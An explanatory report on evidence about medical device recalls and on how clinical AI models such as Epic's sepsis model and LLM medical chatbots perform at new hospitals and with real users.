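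On their own, these differences are too small to give a regulator much reason to treat one device differently from another. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of predicates would raise a device's risk from the average of 11.4% to about 12.7%.

Citing predicates with open recalls predicted recall more strongly. Devices that cited three or more such predicates were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had no open recalls. But only about 280 devices (0.8%) cited that many. Even if a fifth of them were recalled, they would account for fewer than 60 of the 4,007 recalled devices.

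The link is stronger for the most serious recalls. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) compared devices whose predicate had a class I recall with matched devices whose predicate had none. The first group had 6.4 times the risk of a class I recall (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4). A new device has to resemble its predicate, so it could inherit a fault. The two may also be the same dangerous kind of product. An industry expert told RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory professionals, that a predicate's recall can result from a later change to that predicate. If the new device never had that change, the recall is not evidence about the new device's design.

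A device's type may predict recalls as well as its ancestry does. Among the plastic surgery devices that Dhawan and colleagues studied, 14.6% of implants and fixation devices were recalled, compared with 4.1% of lasers and other energy devices. The implant figure comes from just six recalls among 41 devices, but the difference is consistent with Mooghali's study, in which life-sustaining devices had more recalls. In both studies, someone who knew only what a device was for could have roughly forecast its recall risk before seeing any test results.

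### Two studies of AI-enabled devices

AI-enabled devices include software that reads medical scans and machines with such software built in. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, catalogued the 903 on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. Of these, 97% had 510(k) clearance. According to the FDA's public documents, 505 of the devices had a clinical study and 218 did not. The documents did not specify for the other 180. Most of these studies did not test the device's effect on patients' health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that researchers had evaluated only three AI devices on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

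Two papers compare recalls of the devices that had a reported clinical study with recalls of those that did not. Their results seem at first to conflict. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a strong association between missing validation and recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker association that could be due to chance.

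| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled devices | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 43 of 903 (4.8%) |
| Devices of concern | No validation reported | Documents silent about a clinical study |
| What the model predicts | Whether a device ever had a recall | How soon a device had a recall |
| Result (95% interval) | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) |

An odds ratio compares the number of recalled devices per unrecalled device in two groups. Because recalls are rare here, it is close to the ratio of the two recall rates and shouldn't differ much from a hazard ratio. The choice of ratio therefore explains little of the gap between 2.8 and 1.39.

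The underlying data don't differ much either. In Ren's data, before any adjustment, the recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a study, 7.2% for devices whose documents didn't state whether there was one, and 2.6% for devices with a study. Combining the first two groups, as a simple division into "reported" and "not reported" would, gives an odds ratio of about 3.1, slightly higher than Lee's. Most of the gap must come from Ren's statistical model.

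The model sensibly adjusted for whether a device included hardware. Devices that combined software with hardware were recalled 12.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for software alone. If the hardware devices were also less likely to report a clinical study, some of the apparent effect of missing studies would be due to hardware. Lee and colleagues adjusted for specialty, company type and clearance period, but not for hardware, so their estimate may be too high.

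Ren's model also adjusted for problems reported after release, which is harder to defend. Suppose a company skips a clinical study, its software then gives wrong readings in hospitals, and the complaints lead to a recall. Comparing only devices with similar complaints will hide much of the harm done by skipping the study. Some of the reports were European safety notices, in which manufacturers announce corrective actions, so they may describe the very problem that led to the US recall. The model also shrank weak effects towards zero to guard against false findings, because it had more than 30 possible predictors and only 43 recalled devices. Both the adjustment and the shrinkage could make the estimate too low.

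Ren and colleagues nonetheless describe missing study information as a risk factor. Their standard was a modeled probability of at least 80% that the hazard ratio was above 1. This is more lenient than requiring the 95% interval to exclude 1, and the interval for missing study information includes 1. The estimates for individual devices are just as uncertain. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% when this information was missing. The interval around each figure ran from below 2% to above 12%.

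The teams also counted recalls differently. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a device with an FDA recall number as a separate event, which gave 182 events for 60 devices. Of these events, 43.4% happened within a year of clearance. A few devices with many recall numbers could have produced that result, and newer devices had not been on sale long enough to have late recalls. Lee's estimates of time to first recall allow for both problems and show a similar pattern. An estimated 3.4% of devices were recalled within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two fifths of those recalled within five years were first recalled in year one.

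Both teams worked from the FDA's list in the second half of 2024, so their samples must overlap heavily, and the studies are best read as two analyses of much the same data. The strongest predictor in *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool that scores an AI device's risk of recall when it is cleared, is the number of patients in the device's clinical trials. But its developers built the tool on Lee's data, so this is not a third independent result.

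AI devices without a reported clinical study were recalled about three times as often as those with one, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the missing studies. In Lee's analysis, recalls were even more strongly associated with whether the device's maker was publicly traded. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events, and the odds ratio for being publicly traded was 5.9. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch sooner. Public companies may also sell more units per product, which would give faults more chances to appear.

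Neither team could test whether devices that scored better before release had fewer recalls. Windecker and colleagues found that only three of the 43 recalled devices had published figures for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of people with and without a condition whom the device classifies correctly.

Better scores would not have prevented every recall. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) traced 42% of 162 recalls of AI devices to software design, compared with 7% of recalls of other 510(k) devices. Some software faults make readings less accurate, but others, such as a display that attaches a scan to the wrong patient, might never show up in a study that checks a model's answers on stored images. Ren's team also found that reports of problems with how people used the device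 were common among recalled products.

### Why a recall is not a failure rate

All these studies treat a recall as a sign that a device failed in use, but a list of recalled devices doesn't show how many times each device failed or was used. A device that fails in 1% of 1,000 uses fails ten times, while one that fails in 0.01% of a million uses fails a hundred times. The second device's failure rate is a hundred times lower, but it generates ten times as many complaints and may be the one its maker recalls.

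A count of recalled devices treats every recall equally, regardless of how many units it covers or how serious the problem is. Dhawan and colleagues list two recalls that differ greatly in both respects. Leaseir Technologies recalled two units of a laser because the console label lacked a required danger symbol. Allergan recalled about four million units of a tissue expander used in breast reconstruction because its textured surface was linked to a cancer of the immune system.

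The FDA's recall classes do not fix this, because they are based on how severe the harm could be, not how many people suffer it. DePuy's ASR, an artificial hip whose metal parts rub against each other, had only a class II recall. The Echelon Flex, a surgical stapler, had a class I recall, the most serious kind. Dubin and colleagues judge that the hip did much more damage to public health, but an analysis restricted to class I recalls would leave it out and include the stapler.

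Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, doesn't appear in recall counts. Bayer voluntarily took it off the market after safety concerns, without a formal recall. The legal definition of a recall that Chen and colleagues quote excludes market withdrawals, so Essure looks as safe in these data as a device that never caused trouble. Dubin and colleagues give another example, the laparoscopic morcellator, which surgeons use to cut up tissue inside the body. It can spread cancerous cells, and the FDA issued public warnings about it, but no recall followed.

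Whether a recall happens depends on what the manufacturer learns, what it decides to do and how the FDA classifies that decision. Reports of harm are often late or missing. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events. A company with a good reporting system may recall a device over a minor fault while a less careful competitor keeps selling one with a more serious fault. Kramer and colleagues conclude that recalls are a poor measure of how well device regulation works.

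### Comparing a trial with a registry

A more direct test would compare the complication rate in a device's premarket trial with the rate in a later registry, a database that follows patients who receive the device in ordinary care. The recall studies by Dubin, Lee and Ren and their colleagues cannot make this comparison because they report no complication rates from trials or registries. Dubin's accounts of the DePuy hip and Essure also give no failure rates. The recall evidence therefore does not show how much complication rates typically differ between trials and ordinary care. Many 510(k) devices have no trial to use in such a comparison.

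A trial's complication rate should be compared with a registry's over the same length of time. Suppose 2% of the patients who have not yet had a complication develop one each year. A trial that follows patients for nine months will measure a rate of about 1.5%, and a registry that follows patients for five years will measure 9.6%, which is more than six times higher even though the trial was accurate. A fair comparison would use the registry's rate at nine months, but it would not test any forecast about later years.

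The patients in the trial and the registry also have to be comparable. Doctors who try a new device in a trial sometimes practise on a few "training" patients first. Of the 123 heart-device studies that Kramer and colleagues describe, 20 enrolled such patients, and only one included them in its safety results. A registry of ordinary care would normally include each doctor's first patients. If complications are more common while doctors are learning, the registry will show a higher rate than the trial even if the device and the doctors are equally good in both.

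Small trials also estimate complication rates imprecisely. Suppose a trial of 308 patients, the average in those studies, finds six complications, a rate of 1.9%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.7% to 4.2%. If a registry later reported 4%, about twice the trial's rate, the difference might still be due to chance.

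## How much accuracy do clinical AI models lose at new hospitals?

Unlike recall records, studies that test clinical AI at new hospitals can compare a model's accuracy before and after the move.

### Testing a finished model somewhere else

Developers usually build a model from some of their patients' records and test it on the rest. In this internal validation, the test patients are new to the model, but they share hospitals, scanners and doctors with the patients used to train it. External validation uses patients from a source that contributed nothing to the model, such as another hospital or country.

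Both kinds of test usually report the AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A loss of 0.10 is large. For example, a model that falls from 0.90 to 0.80 goes from ranking 10% of these pairs in the wrong order to 20%.

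### What the reviews found

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms that use deep learning, or many-layered neural networks, to diagnose from medical images. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* breaks down the results.

| Change in AUC on outside patients | Algorithms | Share |
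|---|---|---|
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 | 47% |
| Rose by 0.05 or more | 4 | 5% |

If even tiny drops count, 70 of the 86 models did worse on outside patients. The external test sets were usually smaller than the development sets, and a small test set gives a noisy AUC. Noise raises some results and lowers others, so it can't explain why so many fell, but it may have exaggerated the biggest falls. Yu and colleagues also warn that the rises may be misleading, since an outside test set can be unrepresentative or overlap with the training data.

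Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 deep learning studies from 2015 to 2019. Only 169 had any external validation, and 77 reported results that allowed a direct comparison. In those 77, performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Sixty lost 10% or less.

Kelly's average is hard to compare with Yu's result, although it looks milder, because it combines AUC with other measures, such as how well a model's outline of a tumour overlaps an expert's. If an AUC of 0.90 fell by 6%, it would be about 0.85, roughly the cutoff for "changed little" in the table above. Kelly and colleagues also suspect that published results are too favourable, since a team whose model performs much worse at the next hospital may decide not to publish.

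More recent reviews report losses of similar size. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, which covers intensive care models, reports that AUCs often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on outside patients. *Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026) gives a median loss of 0.09 across 100 imaging studies. This second paper deserves little weight because its literature search supposedly found exactly 100 records and all of them qualified, which rarely happens in a real search.

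### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals want to catch sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, early because prompt antibiotics save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to a large share of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations and reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

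Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, was not among the three. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 hospital stays there and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67% of the total). Only 183 of the cases it caught were patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

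The drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 reflects both a new hospital and a different standard for a correct prediction. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, explains this difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* and adds that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong.

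Epic disputed the findings. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, a spokesperson said that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that their low threshold would suit only a rapid response team willing to assess many patients. But Michigan Medicine used that threshold in practice, and it was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the 67% of cases it already missed. It would not have changed the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. Since the model's coefficients were fixed, local tuning probably could not have improved that ranking much.

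Epic made a better point about the 183 patients in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, saying that the model would probably have identified them in real time when others might have missed them. That is a real benefit, but the model issued 38 alerts for each such patient.

Michigan's result was fairly typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools at 34 sites. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The tools' averages were consistently below Epic's own figures, and three of the five fell below the confidence intervals it had reported. Epic answered that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

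The second version of the sepsis model, released in 2022, did much better. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. Epic's range predicted these results well, with one system just below it and two above.

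All four health systems, however, had fine-tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on, so this was not a pure external validation, and nobody knows how the untuned model would have done. The patients and the definition of sepsis also differed from those in the 2021 study. When the researchers ran the old version on the new patients, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so part of the apparent improvement since 2021 comes from these differences in the test.

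The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores from before that point. This removed 10% of the sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30% at Michigan. At a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining Michigan cases, the model would catch about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

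### What the AUC leaves out

A hospital cannot work out from a model's AUC alone how often the model's alerts will be wrong, because that also depends on how common the illness is among its patients. Suppose a model has the same AUC at two hospitals, and at both it flags 80% of the patients who are ill (80% sensitivity) and 10% of those who aren't (90% specificity). If 200 of every 1,000 patients at the first hospital are ill, the model raises 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so 33% of its alerts are wrong. If only 20 of every 1,000 are ill at the second, it raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 86% are wrong.

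The table illustrates this with two of the health systems that tested Epic's second version, using the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each. The counts of missed cases and false alarms are calculated from the rates that Wong, Currey and colleagues report.

| | Oregon Health & Science University | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases per 1,000 encounters | 64 | 18 |
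| Missed cases per 1,000 encounters | about 26 | about 7 |
| False alarms per 1,000 encounters | about 110 | about 40 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 26% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the higher AUC and fewer failures of both kinds per 1,000 encounters, but a smaller share of its alerts were for patients with sepsis than in Oregon. Which site did better depends on whether the failure rate is measured per patient or per alert.

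The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. If a model's scores were all half as high at a new hospital, the AUC would be the same, but far fewer patients would reach the alert threshold. Something similar happened with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which needed a threshold of 37 to catch 60% of sepsis cases at Emory but 14 at Michigan. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. *External Validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026) describes a model that had a good AUC of 0.815 across three health systems, but very low sensitivity. The model underestimated the risk of patients who went on to have problems.

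A small difference in AUC can accompany a large difference in failures. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* reports a pooled AUC of 0.93 for studies with internal validation and 0.90 for studies with external validation. Sensitivity was 89% in the first group and 83% in the second, so the second group missed 17 cancers per 100 and the first missed 11, a difference of about 55%. The groups contained different studies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a new hospital.

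### Why accuracy changes from one hospital to another

A model can be less accurate at a new hospital because the patients are different. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the first version of Epic's model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. Patients with cancer or several illnesses can look very unwell without having sepsis, which makes them hard to rank by sepsis risk.

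The mix of patients affects a model's measured accuracy even if the model handles each patient equally well everywhere. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to a ward from the emergency department. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. It's easy to rank somebody with a sprained wrist below somebody with sepsis, and thousands of such comparisons raise the overall AUC. A hospital that left those visits out of its evaluation would report a much lower AUC for the same model.

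A model may also pick up cues that work only where it was trained. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others. Ranking the X-rays by source alone would give an AUC of 0.86. Neural networks could identify the source of an X-ray almost perfectly, so the pneumonia network could have used this shortcut. Its AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University. An internal test couldn't have exposed the problem, because the shortcut works just as well on X-rays set aside from the same sources.

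Hospitals also differ in their equipment and record-keeping. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a meta-analysis of software that screens retinal photographs for a common eye disease, reports a specificity of 93% with desktop cameras and 85% with smartphones. Only two studies used smartphones, so the difference may well be due to chance. The evidence on records is firmer, because the missing blood counts at Michigan and Emory come from the same study of the same model. Even if two hospitals have equally ill patients, the model can score fewer of them in time at the hospital that draws and processes blood more slowly.

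Some predictors mostly reflect what the doctor already suspects. If a doctor orders antibiotics because a patient seems to have sepsis, a model that uses the order as a predictor will predict sepsis very well but give the doctor no new information. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* cites reports that having had certain tests was associated with illness regardless of the results, since doctors tend to order them only once they are worried.

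Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much the measured accuracy of the first version of Epic's sepsis model changed when they varied only which predictions they counted. They used data from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
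| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

Before doctors had done anything to suggest they suspected sepsis, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Part of the decline may come from having less data early in a stay. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so the model could often have used those orders in its predictions. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that hospitals with other workflows had published evidence of benefit to patients, which is different from evidence that the scores are accurate.

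A model that relies on doctors' orders will be less accurate at a hospital where doctors order tests later or for different reasons. The second version of Epic's sepsis model seems to rely on them less than the first. At Mass General Brigham, discarding predictions made after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower its AUC under the definition of sepsis used to train it. But discarding predictions made after the first order for a lactate test, another common check for sepsis, lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

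Finally, hospitals change over time, so a model can lose accuracy even at the hospital that supplied its training data. Dutta and colleagues checked for this every week from March to August 2024 and saw no decline in a model trained on patients from early 2023. That is reassuring for a period of about a year, but it is little evidence of how a model would perform after five. Doctors also did not see this model's scores. Once a hospital acts on the alerts, doctors may order more tests and antibiotics for the patients the model flags. The usual definitions of sepsis rely partly on such orders, so an alert can lead to a patient being counted as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this effect and found no rise in recorded sepsis after the second version went live.

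A model's measured accuracy can depend as much on how the condition is defined as on the hospital. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The 0.09 difference between the lowest and highest is nearly large enough to count as a substantial loss in Yu's review.

### Models that kept their accuracy

Performance changed little for nearly half the algorithms in Yu's review, so large losses are not inevitable. In the meta-analysis of eye software, studies with external validation had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 94%, about the same as the 90% and 91% in studies without it. The two groups of studies tested different models, so the figures can't show how much accuracy any one model lost, but they don't suggest a large general drop on outside patients.

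Mammography is probably the most encouraging field, perhaps because clinics take breast X-rays from standard positions and the answer is a clear yes or no. In *Independent External Validation of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Automated Interpretation*, Anderson, Marinovich and colleagues (2022) found 13 independent external validations published by the end of 2020. In one of them, a combination of eight algorithms had an AUC of 0.92 on Swedish women and 0.90 on American women. But all 13 studies were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the software on old images with known outcomes. Many of the image collections also contained a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic would see.

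Since then, large trials have used the software in live screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the AI group's rate met the trial's criterion for being no worse than the standard group's. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

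The MASAI trial is strong evidence that a screening programme can adopt AI without missing more cancers. It is less direct evidence about how well pre-release testing predicts later performance, because it tested radiologists and software together in one country and did not compare the software's own accuracy with what earlier tests had predicted.

Some statisticians think researchers can overdo external validation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* criticises journals that refuse to publish any new model without it, because the rule encourages teams to run a token test on whatever outside data they can get. Careful internal validation may be enough at first if the development data are large and represent the model's intended patients. Most developers can't assume their data meet those conditions. The median radiology study in Kelly's review had 460 patients, and 44% of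 the studies used data from a single hospital.

### Estimating accuracy before trying the model

A hospital considering a model may not be able to share patient records with the developer, but it can often share averages. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, propose using those averages to estimate the model's accuracy at the hospital in advance. The developer gives some of its own patients more weight and others less until the weighted group matches the hospital's averages, then measures the model's accuracy on that group. Their *Call for collaborators* explains that the averages can come from the kind of table that opens most medical papers.

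This is the reweighting described earlier, except that the developer matches averages and doesn't need the full mix of cases. A model that catches 90% of cases in patients under 65 and 70% in older patients would have an estimated sensitivity of 74% at a new hospital where 80% of cases are in older patients.

El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2025), in *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance*, tested the method on five large US data sources, building models on each in turn and estimating their accuracy on the others. In 95% of the comparisons, the estimated AUC was within 0.03 of the true one, which is close enough to reveal the 0.05 and 0.10 losses in Yu's review. But reweighting can correct only for differences that the averages describe. It would not have detected the pneumonia network's shortcut, and it can't correct for differences in how soon doctors order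 a lactate test, because tables of ages and diagnoses don't record that.

When nothing is known about a new hospital, the best guide to a model's accuracy there is how much its accuracy has varied elsewhere, and that variation is large. *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,603 external validations of 469 models that predict heart disease and stroke outcomes. One of the models, CRUSADE, had an AUC of 0.82 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.87) in its first external validation. Only two of the next eight validations gave an AUC inside that interval, and the lowest was 0.51.

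The interval was too narrow because it accounted for the limited number of patients in one study but not for differences between hospitals. Across the 469 models, van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated that a model's true AUC varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.055. Even after unlimited validations, the 95% range for the next hospital would therefore be the average plus or minus about 0.11 (1.96 × 0.055). Half the models had only one external validation. Even if that validation was large, the range is wider, about 0.15 either way, because that hospital may itself have been unusual. A model that scored 0.80 there could plausibly score anything from 0.65 to 0.95 at the next.

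When van Leeuwen and colleagues checked such ranges against validations they had held back, the ranges contained the next result nearly 95% of the time, while ranges that ignored differences between hospitals contained it far less often. The models all date from before April 2015 and none analyzes images, so the figure of 0.055 may not apply to newer AI. The figure also includes differences in how studies defined and recorded the outcome, which may be one reason it looks so much worse than El-Hay's 0.03.

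A hospital with enough time and staff can avoid most of this guesswork by first running the model silently on its own patients. Mass General Brigham did so for nearly six months before considering whether to show doctors the scores. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 82% of sepsis cases, and about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis.

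## How do results change when people use the system?

When Mass General Brigham ran its sepsis model silently, no doctor saw the scores, so the test could not measure how doctors would respond to them. Most pre-release tests have the same limitation. They score a system's output, but what happens to a patient also depends on how people respond to that output. A doctor may dismiss a correct alert or spot a false one. A chatbot's user also writes the input, and may leave out the most important symptom. Failures in use therefore depend on both the system and its user, which may be why Ren's team found so many reports of use problems among recalled AI devices.

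### Medical advice from a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' scores when tested alone with the results people got using the same models. In this Oxford-led trial, three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including one about a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

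The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web searches and their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

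| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person using the model named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person using the model chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

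The models alone failed to name a relevant condition about 5% of the time, while people using them failed more than 65% of the time. Some of this difference may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favored longer lists, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The scoring can't explain the smaller gap in choosing a course of action, because everyone had to pick a single option. For Llama 3, though, that gap could be due to chance.

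The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, although it still succeeded less than half the time. Someone relying on the chatbots' solo scores might have predicted that the chatbot users would do better. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action.

Many conversations went wrong at the start because people left out information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

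People also often failed to use good suggestions. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but at most half of the people in those conversations named one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

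The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or less carefully than they did. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones would score higher when tested without users, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether users would benefit. A model that prompted users for missing symptoms, as a doctor does, might close some of the gap between its results with and without users.

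### Exam questions and simulated patients

Recruiting more than a thousand people is slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper ways to get the same information. They first gave the models 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The models mostly passed, but their scores had little relation to how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

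They also ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient, reading the scenario and consulting the chatbot. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well below the models' solo score of 95% but far above the result for real people. The simulation therefore reproduced roughly half of the drop in naming conditions. It reproduced none of the drop in choosing a course of action, because the simulated patients were right 57.3% of the time and the models alone 56.3%.

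The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. On scenarios where simulated patients did 10 percentage points better at choosing the right course of action, real people did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, the two groups' results were unrelated. Simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

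These estimates have wide margins of error because there were only ten scenarios per model. The researchers also tested just one fairly simple kind of simulation, telling a model to act as a patient. A simulator built from real patients' messages might leave out symptoms more realistically, but someone would have to check it against real people before relying on it.

### Eye screening in Thailand

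Incomplete input also caused trouble for an earlier system, Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports a test on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The software caught 97% of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for human graders. It correctly identified 96% of the cases that didn't need one, compared with 98% for the graders. But the test included only photographs clear enough to assess.

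For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses using the software at 11 Thai clinics. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones rather than risk a wrong answer. Many pictures were dark or blurred because nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light.

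If the system rejected a patient's photograph, the patient had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse described screening only 10 patients in two hours. The team then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected photographs alongside the patient's records before anybody decided on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

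The software's accuracy on usable photographs was much more stable, including at sites new to it. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The software caught 91.4% of cases that threatened the patient's sight, compared with 84.8% for specialists reviewing the same images. The drop from 97% may not be a real decline, because the earlier figure also covered milder disease.

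*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a random sample of 4,537 patients, checked after the software had screened more than 600,000. On gradable photographs, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease. It rated four severe cases as moderate, but moderate cases were also referred, so every patient with severe disease got a referral. The sample excluded photographs on which three graders could not agree, which may slightly inflate these results.

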